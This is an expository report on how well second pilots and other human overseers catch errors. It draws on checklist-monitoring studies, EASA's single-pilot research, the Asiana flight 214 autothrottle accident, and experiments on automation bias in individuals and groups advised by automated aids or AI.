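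Dismukes and Berman give a worse example of two people missing the same thing. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation switch on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The crew missed it during their preparations and again on two checklists. When a warning sounded in the climb, they apparently mistook it for a different one. They passed out from lack of oxygen, the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died. Both pilots had good reason to expect the switch to be in its usual position, and a pilot who expects that can look straight at the switch and see it there even when it is set differently. On the 60 flights, Berman recorded 43 cases in which a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or reported a wrong setting as correct.

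Rank affected how often the pilot who wasn't flying caught the other's deviations. First officers caught 12.1 per cent of captains' deviations, while captains caught 27.9 per cent of first officers'. First officers did not make more deviations than captains, so flying skill alone does not explain the gap.

Familiarity may have mattered too. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, against 14.2 for crews who had flown together before. Only eight crews were on their first flight together and the difference was statistically marginal, but the result agrees with earlier studies. It also gives some reason to doubt that strangers make the best checkers because they take less on trust.

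### Unnoticed, unsaid or deliberate

When a first officer said nothing about a deviation, Berman could not tell whether the officer had missed it or had noticed it and kept quiet. Better displays would help only if the officer had missed it.

In flight-simulator experiments that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots who hadn't challenged an error most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it. Captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to hint and were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Both ranks challenged dangerous errors more readily than harmless ones. Some of the 12.1 per cent therefore reflects tact or deference, though nobody can say how much.

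Pilots sometimes have good reason to be tactful about each other's mistakes. A first officer who points out every trivial slip can make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so discourages the first officer from speaking at all. But a pilot can't always tell at the time which slips are trivial.

Silence from the pilot monitoring was most worrying close to the ground. Airlines require an aircraft to be "stabilised" by a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet, with its speed, descent and wing flaps correct for landing. If it isn't, the pilot monitoring must say so and the crew must break off and try again. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews corrected the problem in time and one broke off, but eight carried on and landed. All eight became stable before touchdown, but one did so at only 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. The pilot monitoring did not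 call out the size of a discrepancy on any flight, for example that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast. The airlines' procedures did not require this, but Dismukes and Berman think they should, partly because a junior pilot can state a number more easily than a criticism.

The study's other limit is that some deviations were choices about workload. If a controller calls just as a pilot should be announcing "1,000 feet to go", the pilot is right to listen first and make the announcement late. Berman still recorded this as a deviation, and as untrapped if the other pilot let it pass. Counting trivial and justified deviations lowers the trapping rate. Earlier researchers, who probably recorded fewer small ones, reported that crews trapped 36 per cent of errors on normal flights and dealt with 63 per cent in a simulator. The study also had only one observer, so nobody could check his counts against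 another's, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. The difference between 35 and 6 per cent is too large for moderate miscounting to explain, but the overall 18 per cent is much less reliable because it depends on how many small deviations an observer chooses to record.

### One pilot alone at cruising height

Another way to find out what the second pilot contributes is to study flying with only one. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to judge whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout.

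Zon and Roelen (2025) bring the work together in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. eMCOs are extended minimum-crew operations, the proposal just described, and SiPOs are single-pilot operations, which would have one pilot for the whole flight. The researchers first set out how two pilots handle about 25 situations, from routine radio calls to fires and fuel leaks, and then asked what would change with only one. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots online and ran two simulator experiments.

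Cross-checking would be the clearest loss with only one pilot. Zon and Roelen found that in many situations, some system or procedure would have to supply the check a colleague now provides. They could imagine software providing it for predictable tasks, but not for every decision. A lone pilot would have to check their own work while still holding the beliefs that led to the mistake.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, give some idea of what is lost when one pilot flies alone. They put nine crews through two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In both, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The lone pilot could call the captain back at any time, and the captain would arrive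 about two minutes later. But the captain was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot decided to divert to another airport before the captain was back on duty. Four of those eight choices were later corrected. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without registering that strong crosswinds had closed it, and realised the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. In another crew, however, the returning captain was the first to pick Lisbon and overlooked the closure.

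Other slips had less to do with who was in the cockpit. One lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because it set off another alert. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, concluded that they needed a very long runway and flew about an hour further to London, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose. If it was a mistake, the crews did not correct it after the captain returned.

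The arrangement also separated responsibility from the ability to see a problem and act on it, which normally go together. The lone pilot had that ability, but the captain remained responsible for the flight. Several captains said they would always want a say in a diversion, and one first officer said the decision was not his to make. During the hydraulic failure, one pilot kept flying towards Iceland, and further from the airports in Britain, while he waited for the captain's 15 minutes to run out. Many captains ignored the wait and started helping. Pilots also said that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might be nothing.

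### Falling ill, falling asleep and waking up

A colleague in the next seat also notices if a pilot collapses or starts behaving oddly. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulation in which pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacity as well as a person can. Cameras and eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses or poor light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, though cargo flights have no cabin crew. If a pilot were equally likely to fall ill at any moment, that check would come an average of seven and a half minutes after the illness began, five times as long as a colleague took in the simulation.

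Pilots in the survey mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of impairment. Many had fallen asleep on duty or had seen a colleague do so. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, studied fatigue with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Half an hour into the flight, the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest. The other three ended the rest period after 67 minutes, when they received news that their destination had closed, and faced a simulated engine fire three minutes later.

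Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while they were alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. One pilot said that in an emergency, the exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. The pilots could not use coffee or food to stay alert as they normally would, and their short night would have made them tired even with someone beside them.

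The woken first officers had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. Their crews carried out the urgent steps about as fast as crews who had finished their rest long before. But one first officer judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as well as he could. Crews whose rest was cut short said it was hard to work as a team again because one of them was groggy and had missed everything that happened. A sleeping colleague is available as a spare pilot but is a poor overseer for some time after waking. In a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, there may be no time to wake up fully, since people without an oxygen mask stay usefully conscious for only 15 to 30 seconds.

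All of these numbers are very small. Fischer and colleagues had planned on ten crews flying twice each, but after ten months of advertising only five had volunteered. They paid only expenses, and suspected that the subject's political sensitivity put pilots off. The captains in the A350 experiment waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of sleeping. Most importantly, neither experiment included crews who faced the same emergencies with both pilots awake and present from the start. The A350 runs show that lone pilots make choices they later change, but not that two pilots together would have made fewer bad ones.

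Zon and Roelen conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that the proposal is as safe as flying with two pilots. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems planned for the new cockpits, so they repeatedly write that they cannot estimate how well those systems would work. EASA accepted the conclusion with the same qualification, taking today's cockpits as the reference.

### Who wants the second seat empty

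The manufacturers argue that the cruise is already highly automated and that new equipment could make up for the absent pilot. It would automatically avoid other aircraft, descend if the cabin lost pressure, and monitor the remaining pilot for signs of illness. They can also point out that one pilot already flies alone at times, because European rules let a pilot on a two-person crew nap for up to 45 minutes. The proposal would extend that to between two and two and a half hours, and long flights that now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest could carry fewer. But Zon and Roelen did not expect the proposal to save airlines money unless regulators also lengthened the hours a crew may work.

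Pilots' unions oppose having only one pilot at the controls. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot compensate for leaving only one. According to FLYER magazine, the European Cockpit Association, another pilots' body, said the idea had stalled for now. The unions' members stand to lose jobs, and manufacturers stand to gain a selling point, but neither interest settles whether the unions' argument is right. Their main evidence is a report written by others.

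In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews, due in 2027, until 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA said it would focus on introducing new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights, and would reconsider smaller crews only if the technology proved useful there. Large European airliners therefore still need two pilots in late 2026. Airbus is expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

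### How a poor catcher can be worth having

The nature of the deviations partly explains why regulators insist on keeping a second pilot who catches about one in nine of them. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89 per cent had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. The catch rate therefore understates the good done by a pilot who ignores most of those but catches a wrongly set system.

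A low rate can also add up to many catches. The other pilot trapped about 100 deviations over 60 flights, or between one and two per flight. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 1,700 catches a day. Most would be unimportant, but on one flight Berman watched, a first officer overheard a controller giving another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two aircraft face to face on the taxiway, and challenged it at once. On another, the captain forgot to engage the autothrottle before take-off, and the first officer switched it on as the aircraft accelerated down the runway.

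The count leaves out some of what a second pilot does. One first officer Berman watched habitually paused before confirming an entry in the flight computer so that the captain could look at it first. The pause could expose a mistake before the aircraft acts on it, and it might also prevent mistakes by making the first officer more careful. The second pilot also handles the radio and shares the work when something breaks. In the double hydraulic failure, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload above 8 on a scale of 10.

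A pilot's sudden collapse is also so rare that 60 flights would almost certainly not include one. A second pilot is useful as a backup even if they never have to take over in their whole career. The 18 per cent is an argument for getting more out of the second pilot. It can't be used to argue for removing that pilot without knowing how a lone pilot does on the same flights, which nobody has measured.

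### Automation as a member of the crew

Software that takes over some of the second pilot's checking might also have to follow some of the second pilot's rules. Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed this in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates* (2018). CRM had already expanded to include cabin crew and ground staff, and they argued for extending it to automation.

In practice this mostly means changing what the automation shows and what people can ask of it. Communication should run both ways, so that a pilot who receives a recommendation can see the reasons for it, question it and suggest an alternative. A working agreement should also set out beforehand who does what and when the system may act without asking, which extends the CRM rule about named roles to a machine. An autopilot that stops holding an altitude and signals this only with a small change on a status display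 would fail both requirements.

NASA researchers tried some of these ideas in a simulated ground station, where operators followed many flights at once and used a tool that recommended airports for diversions (Brandt et al., *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, 2018). Operators preferred the version with the teamwork features and said it reduced their workload and helped them keep up with what mattered.

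Several pilots in the A350 experiment asked for a similar tool to give them a second opinion when choosing an airport alone. But the NASA test mainly measured whether pilots liked working with the tool, rather than whether it helped them catch errors. A more rigorous test would plant mistakes in both the pilot's plan and the tool's advice, and count how many of each went uncaught. The tool's source of information would also matter, because a system that relied on the airports and weather the pilot had already entered would have confirmed the choice of the pilot who picked Lisbon, while one that read the closure notice itself could have warned him.

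## Three pilots and an automatic throttle on Asiana flight 214

A Boeing 777's autothrottle can stop controlling the aircraft's speed with only a changed word on a display to alert the pilots. This happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul on 6 July 2013, a little over a minute before the aircraft reached San Francisco airport. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft became too low and slow to recover, hit the seawall in front of the runway and lost its tail. Three of the 307 people on board died.

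The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright) reprints the passages that describe the approach second by second, and *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013) transcribes the cockpit recording.

The pilot flying, in the left seat, was a trainee captain. He had flown the Airbus A320 as a captain since 2007 but had begun training on the 777 only that March. The pilot monitoring, in the right seat, was his instructor, who also commanded the flight. The instructor had been a 777 captain for five years but a qualified instructor for less than four weeks, and this was his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer observed from behind them. Fifteen minutes before the crash, the instructor asked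 the relief officer to monitor and tell them at once if he saw anything strange, so all three pilots were overseeing the flight.

The weather was good, but the airport's glideslope, a radio beam that shows pilots the correct descent path, was out of service. The trainee had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without one, except in a simulator, and he told investigators he felt stressed about it.

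### How the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed

The aircraft was already too high before its speed fell too low. A controller had told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and the crew chose autopilot settings that made the aircraft descend too gently. At five miles it was about 400 feet above the normal path. Test pilots who later started from that point in a simulator could not stabilize the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed, but they consistently could when they started at the right height.

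The trainee therefore needed to lose height quickly. The sequence that disabled speed control took about seven seconds:

1. He had already set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to which they would climb if they abandoned the landing.
2. At about 1,550 feet, he selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the target altitude. The autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle supplies the power to climb or descend. He wanted to descend, but the target was above him, so the aircraft began to climb.
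3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers, which set the engines' power, back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the levers by hand, the autothrottle went into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move them.

The engines would now stay at idle until a pilot pushed the levers forward or something took the autothrottle out of HOLD. "THR" changed to "HOLD" at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around the new word for ten seconds.

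HOLD is a normal autothrottle mode. In an ordinary flight-level-change descent, the autothrottle enters HOLD once the thrust levers reach idle, and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Seven minutes earlier, during a descent like this, the instructor had read "hold" aloud from the display and the trainee had answered "check". This time HOLD appeared when neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle was controlling the speed.

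The crew then came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws bars on the display to show where to point the nose. On visual approaches, some Asiana pilots informally turned both flight directors off and then turned the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both off, even briefly, would have made the autothrottle hold the target speed of 137 knots. Both pilots said the instructor had followed this practice, but the flight data show that he turned off only the trainee's flight director.

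Mode confusion means losing track of which mode an automated agent is in, or of what it does in that mode. The crew missed the change to HOLD, and the trainee might not have worried even if he had seen it. He believed the autothrottle would always keep the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again once he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as he thought the A320's system did. The 777 has a similar feature, but it does not work in HOLD.

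### The last 77 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | about 1,400 | about 167 | The autothrottle went into HOLD |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft was 243 feet too high, descending at 1,500 feet a minute |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed was right, but the engines were idling and the descent was too fast |
| 27 | about 340 | 132 | The speed fell below the minimum planned for landing |
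| 19 | 219 | 122 | The runway's guidance lights showed that the aircraft was far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | An alert chimed |
| 7 | about 90 | 110 | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The speed reached its lowest point |

Asiana required a stable approach by 500 feet. At that height, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path, and its engines were at idle. Either was reason enough for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. But a quick look at the speed and the runway lights would have been reassuring, because the aircraft was only slightly high and its falling speed happened to be passing through the target of 137 knots.

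AIN's *Asiana 214* notes that the instructor did not make the required 500-foot callout, although an automatic voice announced the height. The trainee asked for the landing checklist, and the instructor declared it complete a second later. Continuing the approach was a mistake, but a very common one. The NTSB cites industry figures suggesting that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to landing.

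By about 200 feet, 18 seconds before impact, at least one pilot knew that the aircraft was low and slow. Tests showed that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the crash, so the pilots had about seven seconds to act. The instructor pushed the levers forward roughly four seconds too late, and the engines were still gaining power when the aircraft hit the wall.

### What each pilot saw, said and believed

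The trainee could see his speed, the mode display and the four guidance lights beside the runway, which turn from white to red as an aircraft gets too low. Asiana required him to announce the modes he selected, but he did not announce flight level change, and afterwards he could not remember whether he had selected it. He later recalled seeing three red lights at about 500 feet and thinking that a fourth would mean failing his training flight. He raised the nose to avoid a fourth, which slowed the aircraft further. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), NTSB investigator William Bramble says that the trainee took at least 24 seconds to detect the low speed.

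The instructor had the same information and the duty to watch it, call out deviations and take over if necessary. When the mode changed, he was probably concentrating on the flaps. He then had to prompt the tower for landing clearance and run the checklist. He remarked that the aircraft was high at about 1,200 feet, on the glide path at about 400 and low at a little under 200. He later said that at about 200 feet he had seen a speed of 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. But his words at the time, "it's low", could have referred to the height alone, and the trainee answered only "yeah". The instructor said "speed" nine seconds later.

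The observer also missed the change to HOLD, but he warned twice that the aircraft was descending too fast, calling "sink rate, sir" 51 and 45 seconds before impact. The trainee acknowledged the first call, and the descent slowed somewhat. Wings' *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws* reported four warnings that neither pilot answered, but the transcript shows two from the observer, a possible third from an unidentified voice, and the trainee's reply of "yes sir". Below 500 feet, the observer could no longer see the runway. He remembered noticing the low speed at about 200 feet, but the transcript attributes no speed warning to him.

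Either pilot could have started a go-around, but they had a few seconds to settle who would. According to Bramble, each believed it was the other's responsibility, which is an example of diffusion of responsibility. The confusion possibly arose because Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority.

### Why all three missed it

The NTSB's summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, lists four probable causes, all involving the crew. The pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed and started the go-around too late. Boeing told the NTSB that monitoring the speed was the pilots' job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*. This is hard to dispute, since a pilot who watches the speed can notice it falling without knowing anything about HOLD. But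 it doesn't explain why three trained pilots all made the same omission error. Bramble's explanation is that people look less often at something they believe a machine is controlling, especially when they are busy with other tasks.

Asiana put more of the blame on the plane's design. It argued that inconsistent autothrottle logic had disabled the low-speed protection and that the alert came too late (AIN, 2014). The NTSB partly agreed, listing the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

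The strongest evidence for Asiana's case comes from pilots who weren't on the flight. When investigators described the same sequence to Asiana instructors, some predicted the autothrottle's behaviour correctly, one got it wrong and another did not know. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 said he learned only in 2012 that the autothrottle gave no protection in HOLD. In 2010, a test pilot from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was alarmed when a Boeing 787 did not maintain its speed. He had 500 hours in the 777, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic. Boeing clarified the 787's manuals but not the 777's.

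An Asiana ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and told trainees about it, reportedly including the trainee on flight 214. He called it an "anomaly", and the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing for an explanation. Both pilots on flight 214 may have learned the same mistake in training.

Fatigue was another cause that the crew shared. It was nearly 3:30 a.m. in Seoul, and the trainee had slept too little before the flight. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably made the crew perform worse. But fatigue can't explain the trainee's misunderstanding of the autothrottle, which he would have had even after a full night's sleep.

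The instructor's double role as teacher and monitor probably mattered more. A teacher has reason to let a trainee find and fix a mistake, while a monitor should point it out immediately. Bramble found that teaching blurred the two pilots' jobs, with the instructor initiating more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would and the trainee deferring more than a pilot flying normally would. The instructor had also never supervised a trainee on an airline flight while a more experienced instructor watched. The NTSB's slides, *Operational Factors*, conclude that the trainee needed more active coaching.

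Some commentators blame a Korean habit of deferring to seniority. Their best evidence is the trainee's own interview answers, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. He said it was "very hard" for people of lower rank to consider a go-around, and that the instructor had the authority. He also said he had taken crew resource management training "frequently", so he had at least heard the advice to speak up.

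Other evidence fits the deference explanation less well. The observer was the most junior of the three, yet he called out the descent rate twice. Three minutes before the crash, he had also reminded the pilots of the controller's speed instruction and repeated it until they both acknowledged it. The instructor, as commander, outranked everyone, and he also acted late. Albright argues that the instructor was deferring to the trainee, because the trainee had joined the airline two years before him. But a theory that can explain silence in either direction needs more support than a difference in seniority. Deference also cannot explain why they missed HOLD, since nobody had noticed it. At most, deference took up some of the seven seconds between noticing the low speed and the last chance to climb away.

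### A fourth observer or a clearer signal

A fourth pilot, a relief captain, was sitting in the cabin. If he had been in the cockpit, he would have looked at the same displays, probably with similar training and the same belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so he might well have missed the HOLD mode too. If he had noticed the fast descent, he would also have heard the observer report it and the trainee acknowledge it.

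Giving one person a narrower job would have been more useful. The MD-80 pilots Hutchins described call out the speed whenever it is more than 5 knots off target. Under that rule, someone watching only the speed would have spoken up 27 seconds before impact, 16 seconds before the last chance for a successful go-around.

If a distinctive sound had played when automatic speed control stopped, all three pilots would have heard it 77 seconds before impact, wherever they were looking. The actual alert came with 11 seconds left because its designers had intended it for cruising flight. But HOLD is normal in many descents, so pilots would learn to ignore a sound that played at every change to HOLD. The alarm would have to depend on other conditions too, such as the autopilot being off and the aircraft being close to the ground. A crew might still misunderstand it, but they would hear it even if no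 one already suspected a problem.

### What changed afterwards

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA and four to Asiana. The four to Asiana, set out in *Safety Recommendation* (2014), were to reinforce callouts when pilots change autopilot settings, to have experienced instructors observe new instructors, to turn off both flight directors on visual approaches when pilots are not following them, and to let pilots fly by hand more often. Only the second adds an overseer, whose job is to watch the instructor. Asiana has since added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to Rosenkrans.

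The NTSB also asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls its speed and to have experts develop requirements for a better low-energy alert, one that would consider the aircraft's height and engine response time as well as its speed. Aviation Week's *Some Alerting Systems Work* notes that Airbus had already fitted a low-energy warning to its fly-by-wire aircraft for decades. In March 2011, more than two years before the crash, the FAA had asked an advisory committee for low-speed alerting standards (*Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area*, 2011).

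The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, which advises the FAA, took up the NTSB's request and recommended changes. According to a NASA paper written for the group, its members first met face to face in November 2018, more than five years after the crash.

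## One person or two watching a fallible automated aid

An experiment can compare people working alone with people who have a colleague, whereas an accident investigation can't show how one pilot would have done in place of three. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, a psychologist in Chicago, ran such an experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, using students on simulated flights. A computer prompted the students to act and was occasionally wrong.

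### What one person misses

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, begins with 80 students who each worked alone at a screen divided into four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took constant attention. Another showed a map, and the student had to press a button whenever a small square passed a coloured triangle. A third showed four gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal by itself.

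The fourth part of the screen was for an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Half the students had the aid. The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Its users knew that it could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

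Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent, so the events were easy to catch for anyone looking. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

The aid still improved overall performance because it was usually right. Its users responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the other students. A manager who saw only those totals would have good reason to buy the aid, but might never learn how much worse people had become at catching what it missed.

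Too much faith in the aid does not explain the misses, because the students underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94. But those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They answered that question after the flights, so some may have been excusing their mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, likens the effect to social loafing, with the computer as the team-mate. If that is right, even students working alone with the aid were sharing the job of monitoring with it.

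### Adding a co-pilot

Skitka's next study had 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring the screen but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, in place of a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

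There were good reasons to expect either result. A second person might see what the first had missed, and people often work harder in company. But Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Across all the students, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. A second person made no significant difference to either number. The published account, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), concludes that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

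Missing an average of 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. This comparison is rough because the 1.85 average already includes the pairs. If the members of each pair watched independently, an overall average of 1.85 would mean that individuals missed about 2.6 events and pairs about 1.1.

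That would have been a gap of 1.5 events. With 48 crews of each size, and given how much the crews varied, a gap of about 0.7 would have been statistically significant. So the study would almost certainly have detected the benefit of fully independent watching. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit, such as half an event out of six, so "equally likely" is a little too strong. The study was also much too small to show whether a second person helped under one kind of training but not another, because it had only four crews for each combination of crew size, training, screen prompt and order of flights.

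### Where the second pair of eyes went

Both students in a pair could see the gauges and were responsible for watching them, but only the pilot could respond. A co-pilot busy with a multiplication had to look up, notice the gauge and tell the pilot within ten seconds. For much of the flight, the co-pilot may not have been overseeing the gauges in practice.

Reduced effort could also have cancelled the gain. If two people watching independently both missed 31 per cent of events, each would have to miss about 56 per cent on their own. Each would then catch only about 64 per cent as many events as a person working alone, a larger drop than among the pairs of shouting students. Reduced effort may therefore not be the whole explanation.

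A third possibility is that the two students looked away at the same moments, since both were using the same aid and could take its silence to mean that nothing needed doing. Skitka counted the crews' responses, and those counts can't show whether a co-pilot overlooked an event, spoke too late or left it to the pilot.

The multiplication problems make the experiment a poor test of what two undistracted people could do, but they also make it more like a cockpit, where the pilot monitoring has to answer the radio. A fairer test of redundancy would give the second person their own button and no task other than watching.

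### Telling people to check

Skitka also varied what the students were told beforehand. Some heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others heard that they had to. A third group also learned how people come to make omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

The prompt had no measurable effect. Students who had learned about the errors still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or more than two in five, compared with 3.84 for those who could check and 3.31 for those who had to. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which is understandable because people have less occasion to look at the gauges when the aid fails to announce an event than when it gives a wrong instruction.

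Three further studies help explain why. Skitka gave people written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and the ordinary gauges gave conflicting readings. This time the scenario included both readings and the reliability of each source, so nobody had to look for them, and the preference for the computer disappeared. When doing nothing looked risky, as when a reactor might be overheating, people tended to favour whichever source indicated that action was needed, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

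Skitka concludes that people on the simulated flights failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing them against the aid and siding with the aid. If so, a second person might be more useful with a narrower job, such as reading the relevant gauge aloud before the pilot presses anything. None of the crews worked that way, although the airline that made pilots point to the altitude window until a colleague read out the number used much the same idea.

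### Airline pilots and an engine fire that wasn't there

Results from students doing sums may not apply to airline crews. NASA ran a parallel study with professional crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias was still a problem. But that study didn't include pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether having a second pilot reduced the problem.

Aviation Today describes other trials in which professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flights, the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs that would accompany a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

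When describing how they had reached a decision, pilots were also prone to remember signs that they would have expected to see but that the simulator had not shown. This is a serious problem for a second overseer who checks by asking. A first officer who asks whether anything else pointed to a fire may get an honest "yes" from a captain who saw nothing else. The captain who asked his first officer about the 11,000-foot clearance had the same problem. Looking at the instruments would be a better check.

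The research group also tried to make pilots check more by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only when they went back through the results, so it doesn't establish that organisations should foster this feeling. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment does suggest that naming someone as accountable will not necessarily make them check.

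### Groups advised by an AI model

Newer experiments give people harder judgments than monitoring gauges and let them discuss their answers. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

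When the program was wrong, groups gave the same wrong answer 68 per cent of the time and individuals did so 53 per cent of the time. When it was right, groups rejected its answer 24 per cent of the time and individuals 37 per cent. These effects nearly cancelled out because the program was right in only about 57 per cent of the cases. In a hundred such cases, where the program was right, a group would get about seven more right than an individual, and where it was wrong, about six more wrong. Overall accuracy was 57.8 per cent for groups and 55.3 per cent for individuals, which is not a significant difference.

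These were not clear-cut commission errors. Participants in Skitka's task could see that an instruction was wrong by glancing at the gauge, but no one could tell from a defendant's profile what that person would do in the next two years. Some groups may also have reached the program's wrong answer on their own.

The chat records show one way a group can lose the benefit of its extra members. When people could not persuade one another, some suggested going with the machine's answer. Disagreement between people is a useful sign that a case needs a closer look, but these groups settled it by adopting the answer they were meant to judge. The requirement to agree probably encouraged this.

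Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while for groups the gap was under two points. Groups also gave the program more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but no more of the blame for wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions alone, with advice from an AI system that was right three quarters of the time. When the interface gave more detail about the AI's advice, people accepted more of the correct advice (77 per cent, up from 68) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35 per cent, down from 44). The extra detail had much the same effect as extra people had in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, making agreement with the AI more common without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

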